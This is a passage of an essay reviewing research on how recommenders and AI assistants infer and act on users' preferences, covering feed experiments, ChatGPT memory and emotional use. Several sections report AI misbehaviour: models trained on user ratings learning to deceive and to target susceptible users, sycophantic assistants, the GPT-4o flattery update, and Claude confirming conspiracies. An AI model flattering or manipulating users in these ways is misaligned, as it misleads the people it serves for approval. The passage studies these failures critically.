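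The researchers also had an assistant built on this method observe 12 people's computer use for at least four days and propose actions. Participants rated its actions significantly higher for meeting their underlying needs than those of an assistant without the inferred motives, and just as high for short-term usefulness. This is the most direct attempt in this section to serve what people need instead of what they usually do.

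The study is small, and it measures success by what people think of a proposal. A participant might reject a true but unwelcome explanation or accept a flattering false one. The system also relies on a language model's assumptions about how behaviour relates to motives. When someone abandons three note-taking apps in a week, the system may infer that they enjoy setting up tools more than using them, but they may not have found one that works. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative assumptions, and the participants' ratings are only a partial check on them.

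Zhao and colleagues' ratings do not measure whether anyone learned more, slept better or was glad of the help a month later. Nor do the other scores in this section, which compare a model's output with a past choice, an answer key, a judge's standard or an immediate preference. Researchers quoted in MIT LIDS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* call for better ways to capture how long conversations with language models can go wrong.

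### What a longer history adds

More data reduces errors that differ from one message to the next. Suppose that an assistant tries to estimate from Leila's messages, on a scale from 0 to 10, how much she enjoys cooking. The impression that a single message gives varies with a standard deviation of 3 points. She also tends to mention cooking only when something has gone wrong, so the messages give an average impression that is 2 points too low. If the messages are independent, the typical error of an average over n of them is:

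√(2² + 3²/n)

The error is about 3.6 points with one message, 2.2 with 9 and 2.0 with 900. More messages of the same kind can never bring it below 2, just as ten years of records would still overstate how often the woman in the earlier example quarrelled with her husband. But the assistant would become more confident, because its estimate would hardly change from month to month. If someone's behaviour fits both enjoying a habit and being unable to break it, more of the same behaviour may not help at all, as the proofs about preferences and planners showed.

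A longer history also reveals contradictions that don't appear in a short one. If Leila asks for help with bread recipes on 20 weekends, those requests are strong evidence against the note from March. Jiang and colleagues tracked 1,554 interests over 30 days. About 77 per cent kept recurring, 13 per cent faded and 8 per cent were new and growing, so a profile that was accurate at the start of the month would have been out of date for about a fifth of the interests by the end.

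A system has to notice such changes to benefit from them. GPT-5.5 still relied on expired temporary interests, such as planning a cruise, in 51 per cent of cases when it used Mem0's notes and in 26 per cent when it used a profile it had written and revised itself. A note about the cruise may closely match a question about holidays long after the user has come home.

Long histories also have to fit within a model's limited context. Reading a simulated user's whole record took about 417,000 tokens per question, while reading the profile GPT-5.5 had written of the user took about 5,000. GPT-5.5 scored 53 per cent overall with the whole record and 49 per cent with the profile. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored higher with the profile it had written, at 51.5 per cent compared with 47.7, partly because it revealed private matters such as an illness or a divorce less often. In the cases that tested for this,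 it revealed them 37 per cent of the time with the whole record and about 6 per cent with the profile.

The models rewrote their profiles as new events arrived, and each update dropped or rephrased about 14 per cent of the lines. When a profile could hold 8,192 tokens, 91 per cent of the facts remained in some form at the end, compared with 63 per cent when the limit was 2,048. Even with the larger limit, models did about 10 percentage points worse on questions whose earliest evidence came from the middle of the history than on those whose evidence came near the beginning or end.

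Counting the facts that survive can also miss the kind of loss that misled Leila's assistant. The profile entry "Dislikes cooking" keeps the topic of her message but not the reason for it, and once the system has deleted the message, it can't recover that reason from the profile.

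## Experiments on acting on what a system has learned

Researchers can check a system's predictions about someone against an answer key, but to find out whether acting on those predictions helps, they have to give people different feeds or answers and see how they fare. They have compared systems that follow users' quick reactions, considered ratings, ideals, written requests and judgements made afterwards. Most of these studies record what people think of a post, article or answer within minutes of seeing it. Only a few follow people's wellbeing for weeks or months.

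### Quick reactions and considered ratings

The Facebook audit that Kleinberg et al. use as their main example comes from *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023). Facebook may have changed its ranking since then. The study began with a laboratory experiment in which each participant chose four films from a set of 42. Each film came with a recommendation from an invented person whose name suggested a race and gender. The researchers matched names to films at random, so film quality could not explain a preference for recommendations from people like oneself. Some participants had 5 minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds, while others had 15 minutes and a clock that counted only minutes.

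The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones. The table shows how much people and algorithms favoured films recommended by the participant's own group.

| Participants | Choices, unhurried | Choices, rushed | Algorithm trained on unhurried choices | Algorithm trained on rushed choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 981 adults | 1.4 percentage points | 3.1 percentage points | About 1 place | 2.7 places |
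| 753 white men | 0.8 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points | 1.9 places | 3.3 places |

In the first group, bias was 1.7 points larger under time pressure, though this difference could be due to chance. In the second, bias in choices was not statistically significant in either condition, and it was slightly smaller under time pressure. Only the first group therefore provides evidence that rushing makes people's choices more biased.

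The algorithms favoured people's own groups more clearly than the people did. Suppose someone has an 18 per cent chance of choosing any given film, and a name from their own group raises that by half a percentage point. Nobody would notice this in one person's choices, but an algorithm that ranks films by predicted choice would put every film with such a name above every film without one. An algorithm can exaggerate a chance pattern in the same way, so the rankings from the second group are weak evidence about haste.

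In an audit of Facebook, 662 American users shared their screens while researchers recorded the first 60 posts in their feeds. The users rated how much they wanted to see each friend's post, from 1 to 7. Among posts with equal ratings, those by friends of the user's own race ranked 1.19 places higher. Among 200 users in India, posts by friends of the same religion ranked 1.11 places higher.

These shifts are small in a list of 60, but the bias was easier to see at the top. For 104 of the Americans, the researchers also recorded the last ten posts each person had reacted or replied to. Friends of their own race had written 44.7 per cent of the ten posts they most wanted to see, 50.5 per cent of the first ten that Facebook displayed, and 59.9 per cent of the ten they had responded to.

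Agan and colleagues asked 50 users what the study was about and none mentioned race, which makes it less likely that users concealed a preference for their own group. The comparison with Facebook's friend suggestions, which showed no detectable bias, is inexact because users rated suggested friends by how familiar they were, and people don't always want to be friends with someone familiar. The audit did not change anyone's feed, so it shows that reactions and ratings differ, but not that a feed ranked by ratings would have made anyone better off.

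### When considered ratings favour one's own side

The pattern may be reversed for politics. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, collected for each of 806 Twitter users the ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking put first and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users rated the tweets in random order. These results also describe an earlier version of the platform.

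The tweets from the engagement ranking expressed more anger than the recent tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations. If anger followed a bell curve, the average engagement-ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68 per cent of the recent ones. The engagement-ranked tweets also expressed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations, and left readers feeling worse about those opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations.

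Even so, users wanted to see the engagement ranking's tweets slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. The exception was political tweets, where they preferred the recent ones by 0.18 standard deviations. Engagement therefore predicted what people said they wanted tolerably well in general, but poorly when the content provoked them.

The researchers then simulated a third feed from the ten tweets each user most wanted to see, out of roughly 20 available. It contained less anger and less partisan content than the engagement feed. But almost all the reduction in partisan content and hostility came from removing tweets by the user's opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the opponents remained about as common as in the engagement feed.

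Milli and colleagues contrast this with the Facebook audit, in which considered ratings showed no bias towards people's own race or religion. People may endorse political loyalty on reflection as well as on impulse. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of those without hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing users more of their own side. The researchers added that preference for less hostility themselves rather than learning it from users' ratings. The pool of tweets was also small, and half of it had been selected by engagement, so it may have held few civil tweets from political opponents that users would have welcomed.

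Some kinds of behaviour match people's values better than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) how much they cared about 19 values, such as tradition and caring for others. A language model identified the values expressed in posts in their feeds. In the table, 1 means that the values had the same order of importance in the posts as they did for the user, and −1 means the reverse order.

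| Posts | Match with Democrats' values | Match with Republicans' values |
|---|---|---|
| From accounts they follow | About 0.30 | About 0.30 |
| That the ranking moves up | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| That they repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| That they like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| To which they reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People's follows, likes and reposts fit their stated values fairly well, but their replies did not. In code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply counted up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. Replies were only 6.8 per cent of recorded reactions, but they would carry about two thirds of the total weight if each counted 27 times as much as any other reaction. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people argue with posts they dislike and so lead the algorithm to show them more such posts.

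They did not test that explanation by changing anyone's feed, and the reactions came from only 149 people. A reply to a disagreeable post may also express the user's values. Someone who cares about fairness might spend an hour arguing with unfair posts and consider it well spent, while another person might regret it.

### Recommending what people would ideally read

In an older experiment, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) based recommendations directly on people's ideal preferences (*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*). They first asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 news articles, and how much they would ideally want to. They then used these answers to train models to predict both preferences. The models' only inputs were a person's ratings of how likely they were to read other articles now and how likely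 they were to save them for later.

The main experiment had 6,488 new participants. Each received a recommendation for one of ten articles: the one the models predicted they would actually most want to read, the one they would ideally most want to read, or a random one. The table covers the 2,504 people for whom the first two methods selected different articles. All rows except the first and last show averages on a 7-point scale.

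| Outcome | Article matched to actual preferences | Article matched to ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt that the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

People thus felt that the ideal articles did them more good, but enjoyed the others more. In the original group of 898, people whose two recommendations would have differed wanted to read the ideal article only slightly less than the other, rating their actual wish to read it at 52 out of 100, compared with 57. They rated their ideal wish to read it at 65, compared with 50 for the other.

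Everyone had to read the recommended article, whichever they had chosen, so the lower rows show what an article is worth to someone who reads it. On a real platform, 52 of 100 users might open the first article and 40 the second, the ideal one. If users gained nothing from an article they didn't open, the ideal article would have to benefit each reader 30 per cent more to do as much good overall. The two extra answers about paying and returning suggest that a company might still profit from recommending articles that match users' ideals, but participants only stated their intentions, and nobody had to pay.

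Compulsory reading also has an advantage. People often talk themselves into liking what they have chosen, but that cannot explain this result, because participants had to read an article assigned at random. The benefit of the ideal article was also about the same for those who would have chosen it and those who would not.

A different kind of self-deception might explain why people said they were better off after reading articles chosen for their ideal preferences than after reading those chosen for their actual preferences. The model of ideal preferences was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, and the model of actual preferences was more likely to recommend an article about a paternity scandal. Someone who thinks they ought to read about money will probably say afterwards that it made them better off, even if they don't save any more. Khambatta and colleagues asked people whether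 they felt better off only once, after a single article, and did not track their savings, mood or life satisfaction. Even with ideal articles, the average answer was just below the middle of the scale.

### Requests in plain language

People can also tell a recommender what they want at the moment. The system that Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, built adds a second term to the usual score:

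score = predicted engagement + w × fit with the user's request

The number w determines how much the request counts. A large language model could judge how well each film fits a request such as "thoughtful films about food", but running it on millions of items would be too slow. The researchers trained a smaller system to imitate its judgements, so each request needs only one quick calculation by a language model.

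Nineteen users of Letterboxd, a website for rating films, tested the system. Each spent eight minutes searching with filters for genre and decade, and eight minutes with the filters plus written requests. With requests, their average sense of control rose from 4.4 to 5.4 out of 7, and their satisfaction with the recommendations rose from 4.9 to 5.7. The share of films they had already seen fell from 15 to 5 per cent. They marked 16 per cent of the films as interesting with requests and 14 per cent without, which is not a significant difference. But with only 19 people, the study could have missed a substantial change in engagement.

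Participants judged lists of films, most of which they had not watched, so the study measured satisfaction with a search and could not show whether the films improved anyone's evening. It also gave requests nearly all the weight, so it provides little evidence about how to combine them with a long history. One participant wrote a detailed request, then decided to make it vaguer, explaining, "I don't want to just be given exactly what I want". A system that treated her first request as a full account of her preferences would have missed her wish for surprise.

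### Assistants that learn to please

Developers can train an assistant on its users' ratings, much as platforms train recommenders on clicks. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues tried this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). Their language models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this earned better ratings. Even when only 2 per cent of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving well with everyone else.

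This result matters for systems that know their users, because an assistant can use the same facts to fit its advice to a person and to identify who will reward bad advice. An average across all users would hide the problem, because 98 per cent of the conversations would look normal. However, language models played the users, and the researchers designed situations in which manipulation would be rewarded. The experiment therefore shows that such training can produce this behaviour, but doesn't measure how often it does so with real people.

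Myra Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments with a total of 1,604 participants for *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model that either tended to take their side or did not. Those who talked to the sycophantic model came away more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

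Participants were randomly assigned to a model, so people in the two groups should have been in the right about equally often. The extra confidence therefore came from the model's answers rather than the facts of the quarrels. Training on these ratings would have made the assistant more sycophantic, and a developer who looked at return visits would also have favoured the sycophantic model.

It is less certain that the sycophantic answers were bad for the people who received them. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions straight after the conversation, and did not check whether friendships ended or whether anyone later had regrets. Some participants may have been better off not apologising, perhaps because the other person had been mistreating them. But an assistant that always takes the user's side does not help users recognise those cases.

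### Ratings that wait for the outcome

Another option is to ask people for their judgement once they know how things turned out. Kaiqu Liang and colleagues do this with simulated outcomes in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, 2025). In ordinary training on human feedback, people rate an answer before they know whether the advice works. In the hindsight method, the evaluator rates it after seeing a plausible simulation of what follows.

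Suppose a shopper asks whether a laptop is silent. The assistant does not know, and three in ten such laptops are silent. If the assistant says yes, the shopper rates the answer 5 out of 5. After using the laptop, the shopper would still give 5 if it is silent but only 1 if it is not, for an average of 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.2. If the assistant admits that it does not know, it might get a 3 at first and a 4 later, once the shopper has checked with the manufacturer. Training on the later rating instead of the first therefore favours honesty over false assurance.

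Liang and colleagues trained models to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Models trained on immediate ratings earned approval while misleading users about whether an option met their needs. Models trained with simulated hindsight, where ratings came after a simulated outcome, served those needs better, including in a study with human participants. Simulating the outcomes avoided a wait of months for ratings, but the method can only reveal consequences that the simulation includes.

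Hindsight works well in the laptop example because the shopper has learned a fact, but it can mislead when the outcome depends on luck. Suppose an assistant advises 1,000 households to insure their homes, and ten later have a fire. If the 990 who paid for insurance they never used rate the advice 2 out of 5, and the ten rate it 5, the average is 2.03. Advice to skip the insurance might get a 4 from the 990 and a 1 from the ten, for an average of 3.97. A model that learned from these ratings would tell people not to insure their homes. Evaluators could avoid this by judging whether the advice was sensible given what was known at the time, but that is harder than reporting how they feel.

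Hindsight is also less reliable when the advice has changed the person who judges it, as with the contented conspiracy theorist in the earlier example from Carroll and colleagues.

### Experiments that followed wellbeing

A few experiments lasted long enough to measure people's wellbeing. In summer 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed. The 4,965 people who completed the study used their assigned feed for about seven weeks. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations but had no significant effect on subjective wellbeing, measured by a question about life satisfaction. Switching in the other direction had no significant effect on wellbeing either.

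The algorithm increased engagement, but users' own reports gave no evidence that it improved their lives. It did not measurably harm them either, and a feed may be too small a part of life to change a person's overall satisfaction. The margin of error for engagement was about 0.11 standard deviations. If the margin for wellbeing was similar, the study could easily have missed a smaller effect in either direction.

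The experiment also shows how an interaction history can preserve a system's influence. Switching to the algorithmic feed made users more likely to follow conservative accounts. Of those who switched, 11.7 per cent followed at least one, compared with 8 per cent of those who kept the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that people keep following these accounts after they turn the algorithm off. A list of followed accounts may therefore partly record what the algorithm once showed users, even though it looks like a record of deliberate choices and matched people's values fairly well in the study of X by Epstein and colleagues.

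The largest of these experiments tested rankings with a social aim. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 American election. Five new rankings promoted content that might reduce political hostility, such as compassionate posts, reliable news, or posts likely to interest both Democrats and Republicans. A control group kept the platforms' own rankings.

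Taken together, the new rankings reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The rankings had no detectable effect on wellbeing, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of that decline came from two rankings, one that added news and one that showed posts contradicting political stereotypes. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X.

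These rankings acted on the designers' view of what would be good for people to see. That view was partly right about society, but the surveys did not show that it was a better guide to each user's own good. The effects may have been small because the extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. Stray and colleagues also note that a platform-wide change might lead people to write different posts, which their experiment could not measure.

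A stronger intervention did affect wellbeing. In a 2020 study, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. According to *Human bias in algorithm design*, by Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, the users reported higher wellbeing and used Facebook 22 per cent less after the four weeks were over. Part of their earlier use had apparently been habit. The participants knew that they had left Facebook, so some may have reported feeling better because they expected to, but their lower use afterwards is harder to explain in that way. A platform would also have inferred a weaker liking for Facebook from the same person's behaviour in the month after the break than in the month before it.

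In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues ran this kind of test on companion-like AI, in randomised trials with 3,532 participants. They adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly, while leaving the rest of its behaviour largely unchanged. People found moderately relationship-seeking models the most appealing and became more attached to them. But a month of regular conversations had no discernible benefit for participants' psychological and social health.

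A developer who looked only at users' attachment or their wish to continue would have judged the companion a success. The trial shows that wanting to talk to an assistant again is poor evidence that the conversations improve one's life. The companion may still have helped some people, because the average effect could be zero if lonely users gained and others lost. Some people may also value the company for its own sake, as they value a novel that does nothing for their health.

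### Whether considered judgements are better evidence

Several of these studies treat a click as an error when it conflicts with a person's considered answer. Morewedge and colleagues favour learning more from what people say, but warn against relying on it alone, because people often cannot explain their preferences. Someone may know at once that they prefer the nachos to the salad without knowing why. Kleinberg and colleagues add that automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones in familiar surroundings where people have had practice. A person who has cooked for years may choose a better dinner by habit than by answering a questionnaire about food.

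People's considered answers can also express aspirations they would not enjoy fulfilling. Morewedge and colleagues note that Netflix users fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream lighter ones. They regard the list as what people think they should watch and the streaming as what they want in the moment. Neither record shows which choice would be better for a particular viewer. A tired nurse who keeps putting off a three-hour documentary may be giving in to temptation, or she may be right about what she needs after work.

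A later judgement deserves more trust when the person has learned something relevant in the meantime. For example, the shopper knows more about the laptop's fan after hearing it than when they had only the assistant's description. If the person has learned nothing new, two conflicting answers may reflect two different standards. Readers of the finance article had learned what it contained before they said it made them better off, which counts in favour of their answer, but they had not learned whether the advice worked.

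Researchers could learn more by randomly assigning people to systems that follow their clicks, their ideals or their later judgements, and then comparing the groups' sleep, finances, friendships and life satisfaction after a year. Experiments on these signals have so far measured only immediate opinions, and the experiments that measured wellbeing compared whole feeds, platforms or styles of conversation rather than signals.

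In the meantime, a designer might trust a recommendation more when several signals support it. This helps if the signals go wrong for different reasons. For example, someone might click on an article by accident but would not praise it a week later. Agreement between signals helps less if one mistake affects them all. A man whose assistant has told him that he was right to stop speaking to his brother may rate the answer highly, come back for more advice and still approve of it a year later, even though his brother might know something that none of those signals contains.

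## Observations of deployed assistants and their users

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose what people saw for a few minutes or weeks. In ordinary use, people decide what to ask an assistant, how much to tell it and when to stop. Studies of ordinary use cover many more people and show what assistants record about them. An assistant's effects are harder to identify in these studies, because people who use it in a particular way differ from other users to begin with.

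### What ChatGPT writes down

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied ChatGPT's long-term memory without OpenAI's involvement. It analysed the histories of 80 regular users, recruited through a website for paid research participants, who had used their right under EU data protection law to request a copy of their personal data from OpenAI and then donated it. Of these histories, 65 contained memory entries, 2,050 in total, or about 32 each. People with very private histories may have been less willing to take part.

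The researchers found that users had explicitly requested only 4 per cent of the entries and that ChatGPT had created the other 96 per cent unprompted. They identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "save". They may have missed some requests in other languages, because the search terms they list are English and 60 per cent of the participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain.

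GPT-4o sorted the entries into categories and classed about 52 per cent as containing psychological information. On a sample, it largely agreed with two of the researchers. Nearly three quarters of these psychological entries, or 38 per cent of the total, recorded something the user wanted. One entry noted a fear of failure in career decisions. Another noted that the user relied on ChatGPT for advice because they had little money and limited access to their doctors. A less revealing entry in this group recorded that a user had compared their hair to a basket of bananas. Entries like the first two contain reasons and worries that the smart pantry could not have recorded.

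OpenAI's policy was that ChatGPT should not store sensitive information unless the user asked, but 35 per cent of participants had health information in their stored entries. Such a policy protects privacy, but an assistant that kept no health information would have no record of a user's cherry allergy.

Dash and colleagues describe 84 per cent of the entries as grounded in what the user had said. They measured this by checking how many of an entry's words also appeared in earlier text, and the figure depends on which text they included.

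| Text compared with the entry | Overlap |
|---|---|
| The message that triggered the entry | 47% |
| The user's messages in that conversation | 63% |
| The same, plus earlier entries from that conversation | 70% |
| The same, plus entries from past conversations | 84% |

The last two rows include ChatGPT's own notes, so an entry that repeated an earlier mistake would count as grounded. The researchers suggest that earlier entries may influence later ones, as they did when Leila's assistant concluded that she disliked cooking.

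In a second check, GPT-4o judged whether each entry followed from the user's history. It rated 77 per cent as directly stated or paraphrased, 14 per cent as logically inferred, and 9 per cent as weakly supported or unsupported. Some entries were rated low because the information came from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see. Others went beyond what the user had said. For example, one user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. This is a reasonable guess, but the user might have been choosing music for someone else.

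### Faithful notes about a changing life

Neither check involved asking participants whether an entry was true of them. An entry can match a conversation and still misdescribe the person's life, because the conversation may be a poor sample of it. One entry in the audit recorded that a user had felt lonely at times, despite having friends and family, and wanted more companionship. If that user has since joined a choir and made friends there, they may have had no reason to tell ChatGPT.

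People can also be wrong about themselves. The father who cancelled 40 of 50 dinners with his children would sincerely tell an assistant that his family comes first, and the assistant would record this accurately. Checking the note against the transcript would confirm that he said it, but wouldn't show that he had cancelled the dinners.

Dash and colleagues found many more desires and intentions in the entries than passing emotions, which they take as a sign that ChatGPT tends to record lasting facts about a person. But desires vary in how long they last. If a man writes in the first week of January that he wants to change his life, the entry would look the same whether he had wanted this for ten years or two days.

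OpenAI has since changed how memory works. The audit covered "saved memories", which OpenAI launched in April 2024. According to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's post about the changes, this feature relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip, though the audit found few such instructions. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process that draws notes from many past conversations, and in June 2026 it began introducing a more capable version. Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT has stored. The system also updates notes as time passes, so "going to Singapore in July" becomes "went to Singapore in July 2026". Depending on the user's plan and region, memory can also draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail, which may contain information about parts of users' lives that they never discuss with ChatGPT.

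OpenAI tests how well ChatGPT remembers facts, follows preferences and keeps its memories up to date. Between 2025 and 2026, the scores rose from 67.9 to 82.8 per cent for recall, from 55.3 to 71.3 for preferences and from 52.2 to 75.1 for staying current, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. These are large gains, and fewer outdated notes should mean fewer bad recommendations, but the tests do not measure whether following a remembered preference is good for the user. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, a user asks for help with a trip to Singapore. ChatGPT remembers that they dislike cramped seating when they eat alone, and ranks the city's famous hawker centres (large halls of food stalls) last among its suggestions. This ranking may help the user avoid an unpleasant dinner, but it may also lead them to miss the best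 meal of the trip.

### Emotional use of ChatGPT

In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies of people who use ChatGPT for support or company. One analysed ordinary use, and the other was a randomised trial.

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automatic classifiers on more than 3 million conversations from ordinary use. The classifiers looked for emotional cues, such as signs of loneliness, requests for support, or pet names. The researchers focused on very heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Most of the roughly 6,000 who spoke mainly English rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, but a few triggered some of them in more than half of their conversations. A company that looked only at averages could overlook this small group, as well as the few susceptible users in the simulations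 by Williams and colleagues.

The researchers also received 4,076 replies to a voluntary survey, but could compare answers with conversations for only about 400 people. In that group, people who considered ChatGPT a friend showed more emotional cues in their conversations. This is some evidence that the classifiers detect something users would recognise in themselves. But the classifiers can't reliably identify loneliness, because a lonely man who asks only for help with spreadsheets would trigger none of them, and a cheerful novelist working on a sad chapter might trigger several.

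Phang and colleagues found that over three months, emotional cues stayed level or declined for most heavy ChatGPT users and increased for a minority. They could not tell whether the model or events in users' lives caused the increases. For example, someone who starts confiding in ChatGPT every night may have grown attached to it or may have just lost a parent.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. Because of this random assignment, the trial could address causes more directly than observation alone could. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot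 and problematic use of it. Of 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished, so the results may not apply to those who did not finish.

In the revised version of the study, the researchers report no significant effects of the assigned voice or topic. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. This replaces some of the more specific findings in the first reports. For example, OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reported that voice modes were associated with better wellbeing when people used them briefly. That analysis adjusted for how long people used ChatGPT, which participants partly decided after they were assigned to groups. If an engaging voice draws lonely people into longer sessions, people with equal usage in different groups are no longer comparable.

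On average, participants were less lonely and socialised less by the end of the month. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether ChatGPT caused either change. The link with heavy use is also ambiguous, because long sessions might make people more dependent, or people who are already struggling might seek longer sessions. Participants who were lonelier at the start showed more emotional cues in their conversations, which fits the second explanation, but both may be true. Hedrih (2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four countries in which loneliness led people to seek company from chatbots, which may then have made them lonelier.

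The two studies also show that ordinary usage can be misleading about causes. In a preliminary sample of ordinary conversations, most classifiers detected emotional cues 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. But when the researchers randomly assigned people to voice or text, the assistant's messages contained more emotional cues in text than in either of the two voices. The difference in ordinary use therefore probably depends a great deal on who chooses voice and what they want to talk about.

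An assistant has only the usage record of the person it is talking to. If a user's sessions grow from ten minutes to two hours, the assistant has a reason to ask how they are, but it cannot tell from the length of the sessions whether they do the user good. The same was true in the model of moreish content.

### Conversations that users liked and later regretted

Anthropic, which makes Claude, looked for harm in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026, *Who's in Charge?*). The researchers call an interaction disempowering if it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, or moves their value judgements or actions away from their own values. A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They had Claude Opus 4.5 rate this potential in each conversation as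 none, mild, moderate or severe.

Severe cases were rare. Anthropic estimates that they occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. Moderate or severe potential for distortion was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8 per cent) than in those about software development (below 1 per cent). In some conversations, Claude confirmed that a user was the target of an elaborate conspiracy. In others, it wrote dozens of romantic messages for a user to send, with instructions on how many hours to wait before replying. Users generally asked for this help, and few objected to the responses.

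The rates are approximate. More than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. For distorted beliefs, mild ratings were about four times as common as moderate ones. If the model had wrongly rated even one in eight mild cases as moderate, those errors would make up about half of the moderate group.

A conversation can also get a high rating when Claude's advice was good, because the model that rated it had only the transcript. If a woman asks whether her partner is abusive and Claude firmly says yes, the rating may be high because she has handed over an important judgement. But her partner may really be abusive, and leaving him may be the right decision. Sharma and colleagues accept that people can sensibly defer to others, as patients do to doctors, and that what matters is whether deferring leads them away from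 the truth or from their own values.

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion a thumbs up more often than average, and this held for all three kinds of distortion. But people who rate conversations are not typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer.

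Ratings fell below average when the transcript suggested that users had actually acted against their own values or accepted judgements that were not their own. Some of these users had sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had drafted, and then wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Ratings stayed above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs.

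This is weaker evidence than it seems that later judgements correct earlier ones, because the method partly guarantees the result. The researchers often identified distorted actions by the user's regret, and users who have just expressed regret are likely to press thumbs down. They identified distorted beliefs by signs that the user had accepted them, and users who accept a belief have no reason to complain about it. The more useful finding is about users who kept their false beliefs. Some ended relationships or lost money because of them, and most expressed continued belief instead of regret. A system that corrected itself only after users expressed regret would therefore fail those who were most thoroughly misled.

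In the December sample, the researchers found signs of distorted actions in about 270 conversations (0.018 per cent) and of distorted beliefs in about 720 (0.048 per cent). They think these figures are probably a lower bound, because they include only cases that the user revealed in the same conversation. Suppose 1,000 people send a message that an assistant wrote, 200 come to regret it, and one in ten of those goes back to say so. The transcripts would show 20 regrets, a rate of 2 per cent, when the true rate is 20 per cent. Some regrets may also come from bad luck rather than bad advice, as in the home insurance example.

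### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers can train models on ratings like these. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began to withdraw it three days later because the model had become markedly sycophantic. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, OpenAI wrote that the model had flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

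OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to a combination of changes that had each looked helpful, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. The company thought that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought that user feedback had probably amplified the problem, because it can favour agreeable answers.

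An invented example shows how a modest change in training could lead to flattery. Suppose an honest reply to a poor business plan scores 7 on the main signal and 4 on predicted user ratings, while a gushing reply scores 6 and 8. Training on the main signal alone favours the honest reply. If user ratings get 30 per cent of the weight, the honest reply scores 6.1 and the gushing one 6.6, so training favours the gushing reply.

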